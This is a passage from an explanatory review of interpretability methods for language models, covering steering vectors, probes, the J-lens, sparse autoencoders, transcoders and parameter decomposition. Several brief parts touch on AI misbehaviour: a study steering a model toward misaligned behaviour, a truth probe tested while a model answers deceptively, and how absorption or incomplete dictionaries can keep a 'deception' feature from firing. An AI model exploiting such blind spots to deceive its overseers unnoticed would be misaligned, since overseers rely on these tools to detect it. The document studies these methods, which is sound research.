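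The paper proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. The proof uses m random vectors, which in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. If every dot product between two of them is below ε/k, k concepts together can't cause more than ε of interference. Because the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions (which the paper calls neurons).

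They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the k² dependence is almost unavoidable, and it hardly changes if the probe gets an offset and a ReLU. Unrestricted nonlinear decoding would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear readout is therefore a stronger assumption than linear storage, and the number of extra dimensions it requires grows with the number of concepts in a text.

The number of concepts that fit depends heavily on k, the number present at a time. For 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2-7B, and an error of 0.5, just small enough to tell a concept at full strength from an absent one, the formula in the proof allows more than two trillion concepts when three are present at a time. When ten are present, it allows only 13, far fewer than giving each concept its own axis would. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction,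 so a real network could do much better on typical text. The theorem also shows only that suitable vectors exist, not whether training finds them.

They also show that a high similarity between two concepts' representation vectors doesn't necessarily mean the network treats the concepts alike. They construct a case in which all the representation vectors point almost the same way and each is nearly at right angles to its own probe, yet every readout works. This case requires long vectors and doesn't arise if all of them have length close to 1.

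### The J-lens

Probes and differences of means need labelled examples of every concept. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, instead gets its directions from the model's effect on its own output. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains the method.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For a small enough change the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers average this matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts:

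J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

where ℓ is the layer and t and t′ are token positions. Multiplying the unembedding by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction at layer ℓ. If an activation has a large dot product with the row for "spider", it tends to make the model more likely to say "spider", now or later in the text. Sorting the scores gives a list of words that the model is poised to say.

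The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept in its output with how it uses the concept in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly, as if J_ℓ were the identity. The two methods agree in the last few layers. The J-lens also gives readable results in earlier layers, except in roughly the first third of the model.

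One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else in place, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time.

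The paper defines the J-space as everything that can be built by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers averaged activations to get a vector for each unspoken intermediate concept, such as the spider, then split the vector into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part while holding the concept's J-space coordinates fixed, the rate fell to 6%.

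### When steering fails

A researcher who explains behaviour with a direction assumes that they have chosen the right concept, that a single vector represents it in every context, and that adding more of the vector strengthens the effect. Experiments have cast doubt on all three assumptions.

The choice of concept can determine whether a representation looks linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Someone who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model doesn't represent the board linearly.

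A vector computed as a difference of means can mix even a well-chosen concept with something else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets of prompts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and the vector may encode those differences too, which is the happy-cat problem from the worked example.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether one vector works across contexts, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it prefers $10 now or $100 in a week. For each set, Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer, averaged the differences in activations, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream on new questions. The vectors made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely in about a third of cases. This share ranged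 from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Steering worked best when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. If they scatter, their average describes none of them well. Better training prompts didn't solve this problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. They produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that some behaviours don't have one direction that works everywhere. It also means that a vector that steers well isn't necessarily the only direction for its behaviour, because a very different vector may steer just as well.

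For some concepts, the same vector works across different contexts. In the J-lens paper, the researchers replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results: a concept's representation changes with the context, while its relations to other concepts stay consistent.

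The success of steering also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how often the logit lens gives the correct answer at each layer. The peak accuracy predicted how well a concept could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concepts in five models. On Llama-8B, steering towards a continent raised the target word's probability by up to 0.77, while the change for concepts involving odd and even numbers was typically under 0.01. For facts in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect, even though a small neural network could recover most of the answers from the activations there. These tests all measured the next word, which favours the logit lens as a predictor because it is also based on output words. Billa found that a direction for refusal did work at the middle layer of another model.

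Steering a model more strongly along a direction increases the effect only over a limited range. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived predictions from a simplified model and tested them on eleven language models. As the strength grows, the probability of most individual words related to the concept rises and then falls, while the concept's overall presence in the output mostly rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off. The model also gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At small strengths, this damage grows roughly with the square of the strength.

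At very large steering strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt. The model rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, so if the steering vector is much larger than everything else, the result points almost exactly in the steering vector's direction. In the worked example, adding 100 times a_cat to the happy text gives (100.6, 0.8). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (1.00, 0.01), which retains almost none of the happiness.

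The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful behaviour by adding vectors at 16 layers. At strength 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one met the study's criterion for misalignment. At strength 3, 63 were coherent, and at strength 5 only four were. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering failed on about a quarter of prompts at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 nearly always shifted the scores for the answers, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

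### Decoding a concept and using it

An accurate probe is weak evidence that the model uses a concept, partly because probes are flexible. Braun trained linear classifiers on 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and the classifiers separated the two answers almost perfectly, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But with more entries than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any labelling, including a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples and run control tasks, which give words random labels to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

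Even a probe that passes these checks may detect information that the model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained models on sequences of nested brackets. Linear probes could recover how deep the nesting was, how far back the matching bracket was, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next destroyed it.

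A decodable concept can also be a tiny part of an activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) tried to rebuild activations from known properties of the input, the reverse of probing. In the top layers of one speech model, a probe could still recover phonetic information that accounted for a negligible share of the variance. But the share of variance that information accounts for doesn't measure how much the model uses it either, since the J-space is small and matters a great deal.

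In language models, the gap between what a probe detects and what affects the output can appear within a single probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into smaller ones, then compared the 100 that contributed most to the probe with the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 were in both groups. Removing directions that were in both groups changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for directions that were only in the probe group and 1% for random ones.

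The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers chose the shared directions partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller when they repeated the experiment on resampled data (10.5% against 5.9%). But the directions that mattered only to the probe were near the top of its ranking, so someone relying on the probe's weights would have expected them to affect the answer much more.

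Whether a model uses a direction can depend on the task. In another experiment from the J-lens paper, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the J-lens directions. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was just as readable in the J-lens during that task. Showing that a direction matters for one behaviour therefore doesn't establish that it matters for another, even if both seem to need the same information.

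### Concepts nobody looked for

All of these methods require a researcher to choose concepts in advance. A probe needs labels and a difference of means needs contrasting prompts, so both can find only what the researcher has thought to look for. A probe may detect deception perfectly and still reveal nothing about another concept that drives the same behaviour.

The J-lens loosens this restriction because its list is the model's whole vocabulary. A researcher can read off "spider" without having suspected that spiders were involved. But in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and most of the variance in the activations lies outside the J-space. Some of that variance may come from concepts that have no convenient name, or that the model uses but isn't disposed to say. To find those, researchers need to learn the directions from the activations, without supplying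 labels or words first.

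## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of vectors, or directions, from a large sample of unlabeled activations. Training adjusts the vectors until sums of a few of them come close to the original activations. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each vector and try to describe what those texts have in common.

### One activation, step by step

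An SAE has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write them as

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The list f has one number for each dictionary entry, which is the strength of that SAE feature. The decoder multiplies each entry's vector dᵢ, a column of W_dec, by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises the average over many activations of

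L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and the researcher sets its weight λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every vector to match.

The happy cat from the previous section had the activation (1.6, 0.8). Suppose an SAE has two entries. Their decoder vectors are the representation vectors for cat, (1, 0), and happy, (0.6, 0.8), and their encoder rows are the two probes, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The encoder computes

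cat: 1 × 1.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 1

happy: 0 × 1.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

The decoder adds (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and gets back (1.6, 0.8). The reconstruction error is zero, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. A real SAE does the same in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, usually with many more entries than dimensions, and has to learn both matrices.

The penalty slightly lowers the strengths. For a text with only a cat, a strength of f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95, although the true strength is 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer designs try to avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths for each activation, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per activation across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for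 each entry and sets any strength below it to zero.

All of these designs assume that activations are sums of fixed vectors, so they can only approximate a circle or other curved structure with several straight pieces. They also assume that only a few of the vectors are active at once. The researcher chooses the dictionary size and the level of sparsity without an independent way to know the right values. Because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, they weight a direction by how much of the variance it explains, which may have little to do with its effect on the model's output. In principle, an SAE could explain 90% of the variance and still miss the J-space from the previous section entirely.

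### Splitting and absorption

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting.

The loss makes splitting likely whenever the SAE has spare entries. Suppose the two-entry SAE gets a third entry that points in the direction of the happy cat. Its unit vector is (0.89, 0.45), and a strength of 1.79 reproduces the happy cat exactly. The penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.179. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but the new entry uses one of the k places where cat and happy used two. Training can therefore improve the SAE by giving common combinations their own entries, even if the network stores only the parts of each combination.

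Feature splitting is fairly harmless on its own. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l, and a researcher who wants all of these tokens can use both features. Their paper is mainly about a more troublesome effect, feature absorption, in which a feature does not activate on some of the cases it seems to represent.

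Take the concepts "starts with S" and "short", and suppose that the network stores them as two perpendicular vectors of length 1. A dictionary with two entries can represent them in two ways:

| Token | One entry per concept | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Other words with S | "starts with S" at 1 | "starts with S" at 1 |
| The word "short" | Both entries at 1 | Only the "short" entry, at 1.41 |
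| Sum of strengths for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the right-hand column, the vector of the "short" entry now points halfway between the two concepts, so it supplies both. The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but the penalty is lower with it. Unlike splitting, absorption also needs no extra entries. It works only because "short" always starts with S. If the narrower concept sometimes occurred without the broader one, the combined vector would add the broader concept where it didn't belong.

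Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them exactly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the rarer one. The arithmetic is consistent with this result, because absorption lowers the pair's average sum of strengths from 0.30 to 0.27.

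In Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's vector pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to give the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once its "starts with S" component was removed.

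Researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of the tokens starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. The usual way of checking a feature's description would hardly reveal this, because it starts from texts on which the feature is active. If someone used a "deception" feature as an alarm, absorption could keep it from firing on one kind of deception even though it worked perfectly on the examples they had looked at.

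### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

The early case for SAE features rested largely on comparisons with neurons. Bricken and colleagues made the first comparison in 2023 on a one-layer model, and Templeton and colleagues repeated it the next year on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Templeton's team picked 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on text it had not seen. On average, its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

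Most of the features didn't closely match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82% had a correlation of 0.3 or less with even the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer. Some features responded to a concept in very different forms. One was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's own training data was all text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

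How neurons compare with SAE features probably depends on which activations are tested. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares neuron poles with features from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but clearly worse when the test also sampled weaker ones. The 2024 result is therefore compatible with the finding that strong neuron activations are mostly easy to describe, and it may reflect the weak activations as much as neurons in general.

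Templeton and colleagues also reported that their dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got a feature depended on how often it came up in the training text. They estimate that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million, since 65% of its entries were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

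In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main demonstrations with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They found interpretable features and steered the model with them. But the steering depended on the layer, the strength and the context, much as it does for directions found by other methods, and they had trouble distinguishing features on similar themes.

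### Training the same autoencoder twice

If SAEs find the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

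Separate training runs of an SAE with 131,000 entries on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Runs of an SAE with 32,000 entries on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features are easy to describe. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it was active. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1. A single run therefore misses features that a researcher would want to find, and a feature with a good description may not appear in the next run.

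Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a close match and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Features were more stable than in Llama, but the GPT-2 dictionaries were eight times smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow.

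The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. About 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word, compared with 11% for stable features.

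They attribute the instability to the fact that several features can share a small subspace in which no one set of axes is the right one. The triangle from the first section shows how this could work. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart can reproduce any point in a plane with positive strengths, and so can the same three arrows rotated by 60 degrees. Each arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared even though both sets cover the same plane.

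In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues hid 20 features in a plane inside a 32-dimensional space, along with 80 ordinary ones. The ordinary features came back in nearly every run, but those in the plane came back only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the unstable features in other runs. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test, because the subspace had an effective size of around 60% of all the dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably anyway. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

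Changing the training method can reduce instability, but usually has a drawback. The original design, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, had almost no unstable features in the same setting, but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK SAEs to about 8%, where it levelled off. The most promising approach was to pool the features from many runs, keep those that recurred most often and train briefly from there. This produced more stable dictionaries that explained nearly as much variance as before, but it required training many SAEs to get one.

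### Known answers and random baselines

Stable features could still be wrong, since every run might make the same mistake. Checking this requires activations whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made such activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by drawing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and adding up about 20 of them at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

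In the more realistic version of the test, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a layered design called Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%.

Such a low recovery rate is possible because the SAEs found almost only the most common directions. The directions' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% made up about 59% of everything the SAEs had to reconstruct. Frequency is only part of the explanation, though. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance using a different set of vectors.

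The test is harsh. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so 20 of them together add an error of about 0.45 to any single readout, nearly half the strength of a direction that is present. The same estimate gives 0.26 for Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries in 2,304 dimensions. Real SAEs may therefore do better than these did, but the result shows that explained variance can't be used to check whether they do.

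Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. They held one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values and compared these SAEs with normal SAEs on the standard tests. In the version that did best, each decoder vector could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

| Test | Normal SAE | Decoder kept near random |
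|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These decoders are only partly random and still have plenty of room to learn. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, while a random vector in 2,304 dimensions would have almost none. When the decoder vectors were frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Concept detection barely changed, probably because a dictionary with 74,000 entries will contain a few that match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

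Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features were about as easy to describe as those from trained models, particularly for the larger models.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received. An SAE can turn that information into a feature for a particular word, which is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues removed this information by giving every occurrence of a token new random numbers, description scores dropped to near chance. Features from random models also tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

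The usual scores can't separate what a model has learned from what was already in the text, but other measurements can. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that most of the stable features disappeared, even though the descriptions still scored well. Retraining with several seeds takes a lot of compute, but it reveals a failure that tests needing less compute miss.

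### Predicting the output from the input

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP block describes that output but not how the block computed it. Transcoders are meant to capture the computation too. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that a transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from its input, as a sum of a few dictionary vectors. The formulas are the same as for an SAE, except that x is the block's input and the error is the distance between the prediction and the block's true output. Each feature's encoder vector then describes something the block reads, and its decoder vector describes what the block writes in response.

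*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The one drawback it mentions is that a transcoder must imitate a particular component, whereas researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream.

The best evidence for transcoders comes from a language model whose MLP outputs are built from known vectors. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active on any token. Each block's output is therefore a weighted sum of a few neurons' output vectors, which is the kind of sum an SAE is designed to find. They trained an SAE and a transcoder of matching size and sparsity, then compared each neuron's output vector with the most similar vector in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was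 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder, which also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error.

The SAE did worse, which is surprising because its task looks easier. It receives the outputs it must reproduce and only has to compress them. But many dictionaries can reproduce the same outputs reasonably well, and fewer can also predict them from the inputs. A transcoder of this kind has the same form as the block it imitates, which might have given it an unfair advantage, but its lead held up when the sparsity or the design was changed so that it no longer matched the block.

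Some of the features that transcoders learn in ordinary models are neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 open transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron pole. These features were a minority of each dictionary but were active much more often than the rest. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they accounted for more than half of all feature activity.

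These neuron-like features were also more reliable. At most of the dictionary sizes tested, over half of the features that reappeared with a new seed were neuron-like. Increasing the dictionary to a million entries gave only 22,000 repeatable features, close to the 20,480 neuron poles in that layer. In TopK transcoders, many of the other features stayed near their random starting vectors. The neuron-like features accounted for nearly all of the agreement between how the transcoder and the real block respond to small changes in their input.

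But some of the remaining features seem to represent things that single neurons don't. For a set of common two-word phrases, the study picked the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. That text was the phrase itself in 76% of cases, which almost never happened with neurons. The study doesn't establish whether the model itself uses a separate unit for each phrase or whether the transcoder built one by combining several neurons.

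### Useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). The results with different seeds already count against uniqueness. To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had been missing that information altogether. Others made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in another way.

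"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. The second SAE reconstructed 49,152 GPT-2 features from 2,304 parts, using about four for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

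This would be expected if larger dictionaries fill up with common combinations, like the happy cat. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so much of each feature was unaccounted for. The second SAE also has the first's built-in preference for sparse sums, and there is no more reason to consider "words starting with a capital E" a basic unit of the network than "Einstein".

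Both Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose reply that SAEs can be useful without being canonical. On this view, an SAE is one workable way of dividing up the activations, and researchers should choose its size to suit the task. That seems right, but it means giving up on listing every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose recall that many researchers had hoped to do this, and a complete list might have allowed them to verify that the model would never lie. An incomplete dictionary can't support that verification. If no deception feature turns up, the model may still represent deception in a way that the SAE missed, and a known deception feature may fail to activate because another feature has absorbed it.

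The weaker claim that SAEs are useful also needs to be tested against simpler methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues found SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. In the paper's own eight comparisons, the strongest neuron activations always did at least as well as transcoder features. But both results concern concepts that were already labeled. An SAE is more useful when there are no labels, because it can suggest a concept to look for. Researchers can then collect examples of that concept, including ones on which the feature does not activate, and intervene on the model to test whether the concept affects its behavior.

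## Components of the network's weights

SAE features and other directions describe what an activation contains, but not which weights produced that content or which later weights respond to it.

A transcoder imitates a block of the original network, but it is a separate network, usually with many more units, so it may compute the same outputs in a different way. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original weights into components that add up to them. Any selection of components is a set of weights that the original architecture can run, so researchers can test an explanation by running the model with only the components that the explanation includes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model.

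### Two ways to split a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

A rank-one matrix uvᵀ takes the dot product of its input with v and multiplies u by the result, so it reads from one direction and writes to another. There can be more components than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the components, and training keeps it small.

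Any matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. Here are two splits of the same two-by-two matrix, with a semicolon between rows:

Split A: [2 1; 1 2] = [2 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 2]

Split B: [2 1; 1 2] = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

In split A, one component reads the first coordinate and writes (2, 1), and the other reads the second coordinate and writes (1, 2). In split B, one component reads the average of the two coordinates and the other reads half their difference.

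| Input | Output | Components needed in split A | Components needed in split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The four numbers in W give no reason to prefer either split. VPD searches for the split that needs the fewest components on the inputs the model receives, which is split A if those inputs are mostly (1, 0) and (0, 1).

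### Testing which components an input needs

To count the components an input needs, VPD trains a second network alongside them. For each token, this network takes the model's activations and gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 is a prediction that removing the component, partly or completely, would leave the model's output unchanged. An importance of 1 means that the component has to stay. Training checks these predictions by multiplying each component by a mask

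m = g + (1 − g) r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

and running the model with the masked matrices

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

The mask is always 1 when the importance g is 1, and can take any value from 0 to 1 when g is 0. The remainder always has importance 0, so the model must work without it.

The main part of the loss measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. It uses the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Another part is a penalty on importance, averaged over tokens:

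Σ |g|ᵖ, summed over all components

The exponent p starts at 2 and falls to 0.4 during training. The penalty on an importance of 0.1 therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.4, which pushes most small importances to zero.

In split A with the input (1, 0), the importances are 1 and 0, because the output is (2, 1) however the second component is masked. In split B, removing the second component changes the output to (1.5, 1.5), so both components need an importance of 1.

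VPD also can't give a common combination its own component, as an SAE might do for the happy cat, because any set of unneeded components must be removable. Suppose VPD tried this for the input (1, 1) by adding the first component of split B to both components of split A. The added component alone gives the correct output, (3, 3), so the other two could have an importance of 0. But the three components now add up to more than the network's weights, so the remainder has to cancel the added one. The output is then (6, 6) if the masks remove only the remainder, and (0, 0) if they remove only the two original components.

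### What the adversary adds

Two earlier methods led to VPD. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based decomposition, which estimated how much each component influenced the output. Researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance, and each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switched to rank-one components with learned importances and tested them by drawing every r at random.

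Random masks can miss serious defects in a decomposition. Suppose a decomposition marks 100 pairs of components as unneeded, and in each pair one component adds 0.01 to an output while the other subtracts 0.01. With random masks, the errors mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.04. If the masks instead keep every positive component and remove every negative one, the total error is 1.

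VPD therefore also trains against masks chosen to push the masked model's output as far as possible from the original's. An optimizer finds these masks by adjusting the values of r, and training then updates the components and importances to reduce the difference in output. The random masks stay in the loss with equal weight. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out this adversarial step, an optimizer could find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

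### A small model in 9,972 components

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in its 24 attention and MLP matrices. VPD could use up to 38,912 components for those matrices but used only 9,972. On average, a token needed 205 of these, or about 2%.

| What runs | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
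| All components, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The test in the last row is the hardest because it removes everything that VPD marks as unneeded. It raises the loss about 8% above the original, nearly three times the increase that the neuron studies allowed. The components capture much of what the model does, but this small model had also learned a lot in the first 12% of its training.

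The decomposition withstands only a limited amount of adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give at most 10.8, so a long enough search can still find combinations of supposedly unneeded components that severely damage the output.

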